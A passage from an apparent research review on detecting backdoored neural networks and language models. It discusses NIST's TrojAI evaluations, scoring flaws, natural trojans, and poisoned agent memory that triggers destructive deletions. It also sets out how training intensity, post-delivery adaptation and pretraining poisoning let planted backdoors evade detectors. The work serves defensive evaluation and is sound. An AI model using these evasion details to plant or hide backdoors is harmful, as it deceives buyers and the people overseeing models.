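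This gap is not general, so a buyer cannot safely dismiss weak triggers as natural and worry only about strong ones. Nobody planted the 0.9% patch that Tao and colleagues found, yet it worked on almost 94% of pictures. One possible reason for the difference is that TrojAI's evaluators trained their models to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause mistakes), partly to make natural weaknesses easier to distinguish from planted ones. Tao and colleagues mostly used ordinary published models, which are closer to what a buyer would download. They also cite earlier work in which training against adversarial examples did little to remove these triggers, so it may not be the whole explanation. Whatever the reason, a high attack success rate is not good evidence that somebody planted the trigger.

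Less is known about language models. Reese and colleagues found very little earlier work on natural trojans in them, and their own experiments on the subject covered only planted triggers. The best evidence comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition in which entrants received language models with planted backdoors, along with the malicious outputs the backdoors could produce, and had to reconstruct the triggers. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report that finding strings that produced the outputs was much easier than finding the planted triggers. The best entries scored about 0.17 for similarity to the planted triggers, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), and random guesses scored 0.14 because short strings sometimes overlap by chance.

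So the entrants had found many strings that worked although nobody had planted them. An auditor who finds a string that makes a suspect model produce a harmful output is in the same position, except that the auditor doesn't know whether any trigger was planted.

Detectors that look for memorised text have a similar problem. In one TrojAI round, backdoored models given the word "mercury" assigned very high probability to the rest of the planted trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". But language models also assign very high probability to the rest of a proverb. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that searches for such high-probability sequences, and reports that harmless ones were hard to separate from weak triggers.

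### Planted behaviours that rarely appear

The threshold $\alpha$ also affects what counts as a backdoor. TrojAI's evaluators generally included a model in their test sets as backdoored only if its triggers worked reliably. In a round on large language models, for example, every trigger in a backdoored model had to succeed more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the teams' detectors on some of the models that fell short.

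In a round on question answering, most detectors did almost as well on the leftover models as on the official ones, although the leftover models' triggers were weaker. Those models mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a measure of how well the trigger worked, while official models had to score above 0.75. In the round on large language models, the four best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, but their performance varied widely on 12 models with less reliable triggers and in the worst case dropped to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result shows that a perfect score on reliable backdoors may not carry over to unreliable ones.

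A model whose planted trigger works 30% of the time satisfies the claim that no trigger succeeds 95% of the time, so a seller could truthfully make that claim to a buyer about a model with a usable backdoor. An attacker who can keep trying may not need a reliable trigger. If a trigger works one time in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 attempts is $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

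### Behaviours that appear after delivery

Buyers often adapt a model before they use it, and the adapted model may have a backdoor that the delivered one lacked. *BadBone* (2026) demonstrates this with image models that the buyer adapts by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns a pattern to add to every input picture so that the model performs a new task. The attacker prepares the weights so that the backdoor works only when both the learned pattern and the trigger are present. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger alone had a success rate of 0.10% in one test, the same as in a clean model. After adaptation, the rate on standard image tests was close to 99%. Most of the backdoored models passed as clean under published defences.

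The detectors that passed these models were arguably right about what they had examined, since a trigger did nothing in the model as delivered. To rule out an attack of this kind in advance, the claim needs another quantifier. If $A$ is the set of adaptations a buyer might make and $f_a$ is the model after adaptation $a$, it becomes

$$\neg\exists\, a\in A\ \exists\, g\in G:\ \Pr_x\big[f_a(g(x))\in B\big]\ge\alpha .$$

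A buyer can avoid this by scanning the adapted model, because then there is only one $f_a$ to consider. A public repository that scans models before others download them can't, since it doesn't know how each user will adapt them. The attacker faces a similar uncertainty. Help Net Security notes that the attack needs a victim who uses prompt learning and follows the supplier's recommended way of matching old labels to new ones, and that it works best when the attacker knows roughly what the new task will be.

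### A clean model in a compromised system

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing the weights if the model is part of a larger system. An agent, for example, is a language model connected to tools such as email, files and a web browser by software called a harness. The harness also supplies the model with stored memories, retrieved documents, instructions and descriptions of the tools. An attacker who can write to any of these inputs can add a rule that stays dormant until some condition is met.

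Matsuoka models the trigger as a condition $T(x,e,m,h)$ on the whole system, where $x$ is the current input, $e$ the environment (such as retrieved documents), $m$ the stored memory or configuration, and $h$ the state of the harness. The system behaves maliciously when $T=1$ and normally when $T=0$. A backdoor in the weights can produce this pattern, but so can an entry planted in $m$ when the weights are clean. In the second case, a detector that examines only the weights would be correct to pass the model, although the agent would behave as if the model had a backdoor.

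In one of Matsuoka's invented scenarios, a company runs the same agent on its developers' laptops and cloud servers. A shared memory record contains a rule to delete every reachable file and backup when certain subjects come up together. The agent works normally for months, until somebody mentions those subjects in a routine email. Replacing the model would not help, because the new model would read the same record. Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence happening, although experiments have demonstrated the individual steps.

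Conversely, a backdoored model running on an isolated computer cannot send data out. Since the harm depends on what the system allows the model to do, Matsuoka argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify how it will behave in a different harness. A buyer who wants to know whether an agent is safe to use needs a claim about the whole agent, including its memory, configuration and permissions.

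### Is "planted" a fact about the model or about its history?

Tao and colleagues deliberately define a backdoor as a property of the model, regardless of whether anybody planted it. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and some trigger sends most inputs of some class to a chosen wrong label without changing how a human would classify them. They compare backdoors to software vulnerabilities, which are dangerous whether a programmer put them there on purpose or by mistake. An attacker with a copy of a clean model and a few sample inputs can search for a natural trojan, a trigger that nobody planted, and use it.

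This definition is attractive because someone who has the model can, in principle, check whether it holds. In practice, the check needs a stand-in for human judgement. Tao and colleagues use limits on how much the trigger changes the input by some measure, such as the number of pixels altered, and each measure gives a different set $G$. They chose a new measure based on the frequencies in a picture, which capture how quickly its brightness varies from place to place, and found natural trojans of this kind in 20 models, with an average success rate of 89%. Scans for small patches are not designed to find such trojans.

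The alternative is to define a backdoor by what a person did, so that two identical models could differ in whether they have one. Suppose one developer poisons some training pictures, and another happens to collect exactly the same pictures with the same wrong labels. If everything else about the training is identical, they get the same weights. A detector that examines only the weights must then return the same result for both models, although only one developer planted anything. This coincidence is very unlikely if the trigger is a yellow square on a stop sign, but less so if it is a tennis ball, because an attacker can use a feature that is already in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that without strong assumptions about the data, triggers cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features.

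How a backdoor got into a model still matters. A person who plants a backdoor chooses a behaviour that is useful to them and already knows the trigger, whereas a natural trojan may go unnoticed. If a supplier planted one backdoor, the buyer has reason to distrust the supplier's other models. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" when discussing image models, because they think "trojan" implies intent.

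Goldwasser and colleagues add that the backdoors in their proofs differ in kind from natural weaknesses. Using such a backdoor requires a secret key that only the attacker has, while anybody might exploit a natural weakness. The backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For an input of $d$ numbers, the change is about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for a natural weakness. If $d$ is a million and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these sizes are about 4 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

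In ordinary use, "backdoor" seems to mean a working trigger that somebody planted. Inspecting the weights can help establish only whether there is a working trigger. If an inspection could show that no trigger in $G$ produces a harmful behaviour, the buyer would know that the model has no working backdoor of that kind, whoever had handled it. The buyer would still not know whether somebody had planted a trigger outside $G$, or whether somebody had tried to plant a trigger and failed. The language models that Souly and colleagues trained on 100 poisoned documents, for example, had been tampered with, but the attack failed and left no working trigger to find.

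When an inspection finds a working trigger, the buyer must still work out where it came from. This would be a common problem, since Tao and colleagues found at least one working trigger in every model they searched. The trigger's form may offer clues, as a patch that looks like a company logo is more suspicious than one that looks like noise. But to establish that nobody planted it, the buyer would need provenance, a verified record of where the model came from and what was done to it. Even a complete record would not rule out natural trojans.

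TrojAI's evaluators trained the models themselves, so they knew which ones they had poisoned. They labelled the rest as clean and counted any that a detector flagged as errors. If some of the flagged models did contain natural trojans, the detectors had found backdoors by Tao and colleagues' definition, but the evaluators counted these findings as errors.

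## How detectors are tested on models with known backdoors

In most tests of detectors, including TrojAI's, evaluators plant known backdoors and count how many the detector finds. Software engineers have used this design since the 1970s to measure how well they find bugs.

One version is error seeding, which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. Somebody secretly adds faults to a program before the testers examine it. If the testers find 15 of 20 added faults, they have probably found about three-quarters of the original faults, provided the original faults are no harder to find.

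Mutation testing applies the idea to a set of automatic tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on every copy, or mutant. The share of mutants that fail at least one test measures how sensitive the tests are. Engineers try to leave out mutants that behave exactly like the original program, since no test could expose them.

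Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward published the method in 1978 and gave two assumptions behind it. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are mostly small mistakes like those in the mutants. The coupling effect is that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most of the complex ones.

For backdoors, the competent-programmer hypothesis would become the assumption that a real attacker's model resembles the evaluators' test models. That is plausible if the attacker copies a published method. But the original hypothesis concerns people who are trying to avoid faults, whereas an attacker is trying to plant one that nobody will find. The coupling effect would become the assumption that detectors that find simple test backdoors also find more elaborate ones. Evaluators can check this by testing detectors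 on kinds of backdoor that the detectors' developers had not seen, and TrojAI's evaluators did some of this.

### How TrojAI built its tests

TrojAI applied the design on a large scale. According to Reese and colleagues, its evaluators trained 19,264 models for rounds held from 2020 to 2024 and planted backdoors in about half of them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran the tests. Contracted research teams built the detectors, and outside teams could also enter. NIST says it evaluated the difficulty after each round and adapted accordingly, so changes in a team's scores over the years do not reflect its progress alone.

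The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classifiers, models that answer questions about a passage, models that draw boxes around objects in photographs, game-playing agents, malware filters and finally large language models. The smallest models were networks of a few layers, such as a malware filter that classified PDF files using 135 statistics like the page count. The largest had nine billion parameters. The planted behaviours also varied. One trigger made an object detector miss one particular zebra in a picture but still detect the others. Another made an agent walk into lava instead of crossing a grid to reach a green square, as it normally did.

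The evaluators also varied the triggers within a task. Some image triggers worked on every class, while others worked only on one class, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Some were colour filters over the whole picture, which the evaluators called Instagram triggers. To make sure a model learned the right condition, they often trained it on correctly labelled pictures with the trigger in the wrong setting. A single model could have up to four triggers. The text triggers were less varied. They were words and short phrases, and the programme did not explore any textual equivalent of the whole-picture filter.

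The evaluators used a trained model in a round only if it was accurate on ordinary inputs and any backdoor planted in it worked reliably. Accuracy mattered because a network that keeps misclassifying one class can look as if it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme and often turned out to be ordinary misclassification. The 28,235 leftover models outnumbered those used in the rounds. According to NIST's catalogue entry for them, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), some had not met the criteria for entering a round and others were extras.

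Requiring a minimum backdoor success rate excludes models that never learned the backdoor. A detector has nothing to find in them, so this is like excluding mutants that behave the same as the original program in mutation testing. But the requirement also excludes models with unreliable backdoors, which do contain planted behaviour.

The evaluators divided the models in most rounds into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. They published the training set, with labels, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. They kept the other two sets secret and used the test set for the official scores. Teams could submit a new detector roughly every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned their detectors to the test models by watching their scores. The holdout set was a check for this, because a detector tuned in this way would do worse on it.

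To enter, a team packaged its detector as self-contained software and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST did not give the teams the test models, though that would have been easier, because the programme was meant to measure automatic tools and researchers could have examined the models by hand. For the official results, the software also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of similar models, so that it would be useful after the round ended.

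Over time, the evaluators mostly published fewer training models. The first round had 1,000, plus 100 test models and 100 holdout models. The two language-model detection rounds in 2024 had 12 and 11. Sometimes they released only one clean model and one backdoored model. They wanted detectors that could adapt to a new type of model from few examples, which is closer to the position of someone buying a model.

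The language-model rounds were also easier because the evaluators fine-tuned public models. They preferred to train models from scratch, since different random starting weights lead to widely different finished models, but this was too expensive for language models. Reese and colleagues note that fine-tuning makes weight analysis significantly easier, because a detector can compare the suspect model with the public original and look for odd changes. A buyer who doesn't know which model a supplier started from couldn't make this comparison.

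Even in this controlled setting, some of the models labelled clean in the March 2021 round had been poisoned. Reese and colleagues left the round out of their later analysis for this reason, and because the teams had solved it immediately.

### Scoring the detectors

A TrojAI detector did not answer yes or no. For each model, it returned a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 that the model had a backdoor. At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which for one model is

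$$-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it is clean. The score for a round is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693. The evaluators set the target for the early rounds at 0.345, about half of that.

Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor receives a penalty of 6.9, while one that gives it 0.9 receives 2.3, although both wrongly classify the model as backdoored. Teams therefore learned to avoid extreme probabilities and put a lot of work into adjusting their detectors' outputs. In the PDF round, one team got the best cross-entropy, 0.147, by limiting its detector's outputs to 0 and 0.92. Another of its submissions ranked the models better but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. In the September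 2022 image round, a team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions that barely improved at separating clean models from backdoored ones.

The programme eventually switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a model catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoored models flagged against the share of clean models flagged at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

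This change was sensible for comparing research teams, because a team could no longer improve its score by adjusting its probabilities without improving its detector. But a high ROC-AUC is not necessarily good evidence that a model is clean.

### Overfitting and transfer between rounds

A detector might score highly only because it had memorised its training models. To check for this, the evaluators ran detectors from the February 2021 image round on the training set and two secret sets of models. Several did much better on the training set. One team's second, third and fourth submissions, for example, did very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. Its next submission did worse on the training models but well enough on the test models to meet the target.

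Detectors did not score significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not tuned them to the secret test models. The official scores are therefore trustworthy measures of how well a detector works on new models from the same round. But the holdout models had the same kinds of architecture and trigger as the test models, so testing on them could not show whether a detector would work on other kinds.

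The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other rounds, with mostly poor results. Two teams' detectors did well on the August models. One transferred only a little to December's models and badly to February's, and the other transferred only a little to either. None of the detectors that did well in December transferred well to February. The rounds were at most six months apart, and all of them used image classifiers.

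Reese and colleagues were encouraged that some teams' detectors became more general with each round. One team's best February submissions also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But by February the teams had seen the training models from both earlier rounds, so these results show only that developers can build a detector for several known kinds of backdoor. A buyer needs a detector that works on kinds introduced later, and the results on those were discouraging. If backdoors had a strong coupling effect, a detector that did very well on August's models should have done better than it did on February's.

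Results varied even more across the language-model rounds. In April 2024, the best detectors separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. The models in that round had memorised their triggers and fixed responses, which made the backdoors easier to detect. The evaluators then turned to planted behaviours that change the meaning of a response, such as the fictional advertisements. In the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions, the detectors had a ROC-AUC below 0.6, not far above guessing. Their cross-entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than giving every model a 0.5 probability of being backdoored, so they must have been confidently wrong about many models. Other things also changed between the rounds, so the new behaviours may not fully explain the worse results.

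NIST warns on the TrojAI leaderboard site that the scores "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality" and apply only to the dataset in question. A supplier who cites a score as evidence that a new model is clean is going against that warning.

### Combining detectors

Since different detectors look for different side effects, a combination might catch backdoors that a single detector would miss. A group at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, one of the evaluators, tested this on the first eleven rounds. For each round, the group took every team's best submission, discarded any with a cross-entropy above 0.65, and trained a set of decision trees to combine the detectors' scores into a single probability. Each tree sorts models by a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a detector's score is above some value.

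The combination had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in ten of the eleven rounds:

| Round | Best single detector | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| 4 (images, February 2021) | 0.322 | 0.228 |
| 6 (text, April 2021) | 0.256 | 0.146 |
| 7 (text, May 2021) | 0.297 | 0.164 |
| 10 (object detection, August 2022) | 0.247 | 0.210 |

These gains are large, but a buyer would probably see smaller ones. The group trained the trees on labelled models from the round's secret test set and scored them on other models from the same set. A buyer has no labelled models that resemble the suspect one so closely. Some of the improvement may also come from better-calibrated probabilities, which lower cross-entropy even when the detector catches no more backdoors. The result does show that the teams' detectors were not all making the same mistakes, since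 combining them would otherwise have helped much less.

### The zone of correct operation

Another group, at NIST, tried to map the conditions under which detectors work, which they called the zone of correct operation. They had detailed records of how each model was made, including its architecture, training settings and trigger. For each round, they selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.85, relaxing these limits when too few qualified. For each selected detector, they then fitted a decision tree that used a model's records to predict whether the detector would classify it correctly.

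They used Shapley values to measure how much each setting contributed to each tree's prediction. This method from game theory divides a result among several contributors by averaging what each one adds. A large value suggests that the detector's accuracy depends on that setting.

The detectors often did about equally well across well-known architectures and datasets, but they were more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They also did worse on models with few classes. In the September 2022 image round, accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% on the others. This may be because methods such as Neural Cleanse compare each label with the rest, and with few labels there is less to compare.

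In the September 2022 round, detectors found the whole-picture filters more easily than the small local triggers, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on backdoored models that had no filter. The evaluators had expected the filters to be harder to find, and had introduced them because many detectors assume that a trigger is a compact patch. This is a problem for arguments that resemble the coupling effect. Such arguments assume that evaluators can tell simple backdoors from hard ones, but a backdoor that looks hard to its designer may be easy for a detector, and vice versa.

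Other findings did not hold from round to round. Detectors struggled with less accurate models in February 2021 but with more accurate ones in September 2022. Reese and colleagues suggest that changes in the detectors or in the balance of the datasets may explain the difference. The evaluators also did not set every relevant condition deliberately. A model's accuracy, for example, results from training and depends on many other settings, so a correlation between accuracy and missed backdoors doesn't show that one causes the other.

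The study also covered only a tiny part of the possible conditions. In the February 2021 round, the settings that the evaluators could control allowed about 900 million different models, and they analysed about 300, or 0.00003%. Training more would have been slow, because even the simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each on a powerful graphics processor. The study produced no usable analysis of large language models, because the April 2024 round had too few models and the detectors in the October 2024 round were too inaccurate.

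A buyer can use the study to find some conditions in which detectors are weak, but not to establish that they would be reliable on a new model. The buyer would also need to know how that model was trained and what kind of trigger it might contain.

### The miss rate at a fixed threshold

ROC-AUC can hide a kind of backdoor that a detector never catches. Suppose that evaluators test a detector on 100 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Ninety of the backdoored models score higher than every clean model, but the other ten, which share an unusual kind of trigger, score lower than every clean model. There are $100\times100=10{,}000$ ways to pair a backdoored model with a clean one, and the backdoored model scores higher in $90\times100=9{,}000$ of them. The ROC-AUC is therefore

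$$\frac{9{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.90,$$

which by the usual convention is excellent.

With the threshold set just above the clean models' scores, the detector catches 90 of the 100 backdoored models and raises no false alarms. The other ten, which have an unusual trigger, score below every clean model, so a threshold low enough to catch any of them would also flag all 100 clean models. If a supplier has planted that kind of backdoor, the detector will pass the model at any useful threshold.

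A very different detector can have the same ROC-AUC. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with an ROC-AUC of 0.90 again, a threshold that misses 10% of backdoored models also flags about 30% of clean ones. Unlike with the first detector, the user can cut the miss rate to 1% by accepting false alarms on about 70% of clean models. That is a high false-alarm rate, but it may be worthwhile when a missed backdoor would be disastrous.

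Cross-entropy has the same weakness. If half the models in a round are backdoored, and a detector gives 0.95 to nine in ten of those and 0.05 to every other model, its average is

$$0.95\times(-\ln 0.95)+0.05\times(-\ln 0.05)\approx 0.20.$$

This is comfortably below TrojAI's target of 0.345, although the detector is blind to a tenth of the backdoors.

In the programme, the detectors' overall scores did not show that they missed more than half of the backdoors with certain types of trigger. In the May 2021 text round, the 16 detectors in the sensitivity study had an average ROC-AUC of 0.896. They correctly classified only 47% of models with a type of trigger that the evaluators labelled "word1", compared with 90% of all other models. All the "word1" models had backdoors, so the detectors missed 53% of those backdoors. In the January 2022 text round, 25 detectors had an average ROC-AUC of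 0.880 but missed 68% of the backdoors with one type of phrase trigger. These figures are averages over many detectors, and the phrase-trigger group had only about 17 models.

The overall score also depends on how common the evaluators made each kind of trigger. If the unusual trigger in the worked example had been in one of the 100 backdoored models instead of ten of them, the ROC-AUC would have been 0.99, even though the same detector would still have missed that trigger. An attacker doesn't choose triggers in the proportions that evaluators used.

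To support a claim that no backdoor is present, a test has to report the miss rate at a threshold fixed in advance. If $S$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ the threshold and $k$ a kind of backdoor, this is

$$\text{miss rate}_k(\tau)=\Pr\big[\,S<\tau \mid \text{the model has a backdoor of kind } k\,\big].$$

Evaluators need to report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything never misses a backdoor. They should give the miss rate for each kind of backdoor separately, because an average depends on the mix of backdoors they chose.

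The threshold has to be fixed in advance because a buyer has only one model to judge. If the detector gives that model a score of 0.31, knowing that the detector's ROC-AUC is 0.90 doesn't help the buyer decide whether to accept it. Evaluators who choose the threshold after seeing the labelled results can pick the one that best separates those particular models, so the miss rate will probably be higher on new ones. The same threshold may also produce different error rates on another type of model, especially if the developers adjusted the detector's probabilities to suit one round of testing.

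TrojAI collected the data needed to calculate how often detectors missed backdoored models. The Applied Physics Laboratory group built a dashboard that could show the share of backdoored models each submission detected at a threshold of 0.5. But the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy and later by ROC-AUC, so teams had little reason to keep the miss rate low for every kind of backdoor.

The later test sets would also have given only a rough estimate of how often a detector misses a backdoor. The April 2024 language-model round had 12 test models, so if six had backdoors, one miss would have raised the measured miss rate from zero to 17%.

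## Whether test backdoors resemble the ones that matter

Evaluators measure a detector's miss rate on backdoors they planted themselves, but a buyer is worried about a backdoor that somebody else may have planted. However precise the measured rate is, it applies to that backdoor only if the backdoor resembles the test ones in the ways that affect the detector.

Suppose that backdoors of kind $k$ make up a share $q_k$ of the test set and a share $r_k$ of the backdoors that attackers plant, and that the detector misses a share $m_k$ of them. The test then measures an overall miss rate of $\sum_k q_k m_k$, while the overall miss rate on real backdoors is

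$$\sum_k r_k m_k .$$

A detector's miss rate is certain to be the same in tests as in real attacks if attackers plant each kind of backdoor as often as the evaluators did, or if the detector misses every kind equally often. Nobody can check how often attackers plant each kind, because no collection of real backdoors exists. But researchers can check whether the miss rate differs between kinds by changing one thing about how they plant a backdoor and rerunning the same detectors.

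### Weaker triggers

One obvious way to vary a test backdoor is to make its trigger less reliable. A backdoor with a less reliable trigger needs fewer poisoned examples, so whatever side effect a detector looks for should be fainter. Reese and colleagues tested this on TrojAI's leftover models with unreliable triggers, and the two rounds they used gave very different results.

On the question-answering models, the median drop in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Detectors that had done well on the official models did not drop noticeably more than the others, so the teams had probably not tuned them to strong triggers.

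On the large language models from the April 2024 round, the worst of four previously perfect detectors fell almost to chance. The triggers may not have been very weak, since a leftover model qualified for the experiment if all its triggers worked less than 95% of the time, even if they worked 90% of the time. Some of the drop may also reflect luck in the earlier perfect scores, because the official test set had only 12 models, and a merely good detector will sometimes rank 12 models perfectly.

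The two rounds differed in too many ways to tell why weaker triggers mattered much more in one than in the other. The situation of someone buying a large language model is closer to the April 2024 round, which had the discouraging result.

### Where the planted response appears

In the same language-model round, a detail of the poisoning greatly affected how visible the backdoor was inside the model. Reese and colleagues measured this with linear probes, which use a model's internal activations on an input to predict whether that input will set off the planted behaviour.

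To build one, they ran a backdoored model on many inputs and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They averaged the activations over the inputs that set off the behaviour, did the same for the inputs that did not, and took the difference:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{active}}-\bar h_{\text{inactive}} .$$

The probe's score for a new input with activations $h$ is the dot product $v\cdot h$, which is high when $h$ looks more like the active group. Building this probe requires knowing the trigger, so a buyer could not do it. The probe also scores inputs, whereas a detector scores models. A ROC-AUC of 1.0 means every input that sets off the behaviour scores higher than every input that does not.

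Reese and colleagues built probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. In each case, a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response. In the poisoned examples, the response came either directly after the trigger or at a random point later in the text. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes' mean ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it came later.

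No other setting had nearly as strong an effect. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the share of poisoned data and the number of passes through the data were only weakly correlated with the probe's score. Triggers with a response at a random point also tended to work less often, but this does not seem to explain the gap, because the more reliable triggers in that group did not get higher scores.

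A more likely explanation is that the evaluators cut off each triggered input right after the trigger. The activations at that point have to encode the first word of the response if the response comes next, but not if it may come dozens of tokens later. An attacker might choose either position for reasons unrelated to hiding the backdoor, and evaluators who happened to test only triggers immediately followed by the response would have reported that probes separate the inputs almost perfectly.

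### How intensely the attacker trains

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, changed how thoroughly the model learns from the poisoned data. They point out that evaluators choose training settings that make a backdoor effective and quick to plant. An attacker trains the model only once and needs the trigger to work only well enough, so the attacker can afford other settings. They compared three:

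| Training | Poisoned share of the data | Learning rate | When training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger works 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Apart from the 200 passes, the conservative and aggressive settings are not extreme. Both lie just outside the ranges that Yan and colleagues report for TrojAI's text models, which had learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and 1% to 10% of their training data poisoned.

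They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained either to judge whether film reviews were positive or to recognise hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They then ran three detectors: the trigger-inversion methods PICCOLO and DBS, and a weight-analysis classifier trained on 100 reference models with settings in TrojAI's range. On 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round, PICCOLO had caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two detectors had each caught 69%.

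Across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons. On the hate-speech models, the weight-analysis classifier could go from catching every backdoored model to catching none.

Conservative training mostly defeated PICCOLO. Training stops as soon as the trigger works often enough, so the model never responds to it with high confidence. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Even if a search reached the right words, the loss would still be high and the search would probably reject them. Aggressive training worked better against DBS. The model learns the exact trigger so thoroughly that nearby inputs have no effect, which leaves almost no gradient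 to guide a search towards it.

The weight-analysis classifier also failed mainly on aggressively trained models, even though their weights had moved furthest from those of a clean model. It had learned to recognise the weight changes left by moderately trained backdoors, and the larger changes fell outside that pattern. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the reference set. That would probably help with these settings, but it only widens the range of backdoors the detector is trained on.

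The study is limited because it used one small model and the planted behaviour was always a wrong label. In six of the 18 comparisons, changing the training intensity did not make the backdoor harder to find. But detection results were unstable even without that change. PICCOLO detected almost none of the moderately trained models that classified film reviews, although it detected 81% of TrojAI's sentiment models, which perform much the same task.

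### Backdoors learned in pretraining

Developers pretrain a language model on a huge amount of general text and then fine-tune it. Evaluators usually plant test backdoors by fine-tuning because pretraining costs too much. A backdoor from poisoned web pages would instead enter during pretraining, and the model would learn it along with everything else.

Narrow fine-tuning probably makes test models easier to catch. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studies 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The researchers compared each model's activations with those of the original model on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. An automated agent could often work out the subject of the fine-tuning from the differences alone. The traces were much stronger than those left by ordinary chat training, and the paper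 calls this a fundamental limitation of using such models as realistic case studies. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning.

A few developers have planted harmless backdoors in pretraining so that others can study them. *Gaperon* (2025) introduces a family of French and English language models with two triggers, each made of three Latin words. One switches the output from English to French and the other to German. The developers scattered 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger through trillions of tokens, and each sample appeared only once. In the largest model, which has 24 billion parameters, the triggers worked 99.3% and 99.0% of the time.

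Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked at how these triggers work inside the models. They focused on attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that carry the effect of a trigger, they gave the model an English passage followed by a fake trigger, replaced the output of one head with its average output under the real trigger, and measured the change

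$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid \tilde x,\ a\leftarrow\bar a)-\log p(y\mid\tilde x).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the input with the fake trigger, $a$ is the head's output, $\bar a$ is its average output under the real trigger, and $y$ is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large $\Delta$ means this head alone does much to switch the language. They then used the same method without triggers, comparing French or German passages with English ones, to find the heads that normally carry the output language.

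Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared between three and six heads, compared with almost none expected by chance. Removing the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, whether or not the trigger was present, but had no clear effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers think this is because the models saw so much French in training that it is close to their default language.

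Gu and colleagues found that the traffic-sign networks they poisoned had separate groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger, a yellow square, was present. A backdoor that works mostly through the model's normal language heads leaves fewer anomalies for a detector to find. Lasnier and colleagues warn that work on detecting anomalies may therefore not transfer to backdoors learned from unsafe web data.

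That warning goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They ran no detectors, and they did not plant the same triggers by fine-tuning, so the difference may have nothing to do with pretraining. These models can also already switch languages, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would reuse existing components in the same way. Fine-tuned backdoors don't always leave an obvious separate feature either. Reese and colleagues looked for one in a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully", and could not distinguish the trigger's effect from an ordinary word's.

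The model must still recognise the Latin words somehow, and Lasnier and colleagues traced this recognition to the first 7.5% to 25% of its layers. The probes on TrojAI's fine-tuned models also stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers. Models may therefore recognise the trigger early wherever the backdoor came from, but the researchers in both studies needed the trigger to detect this.

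### Sleeper agents

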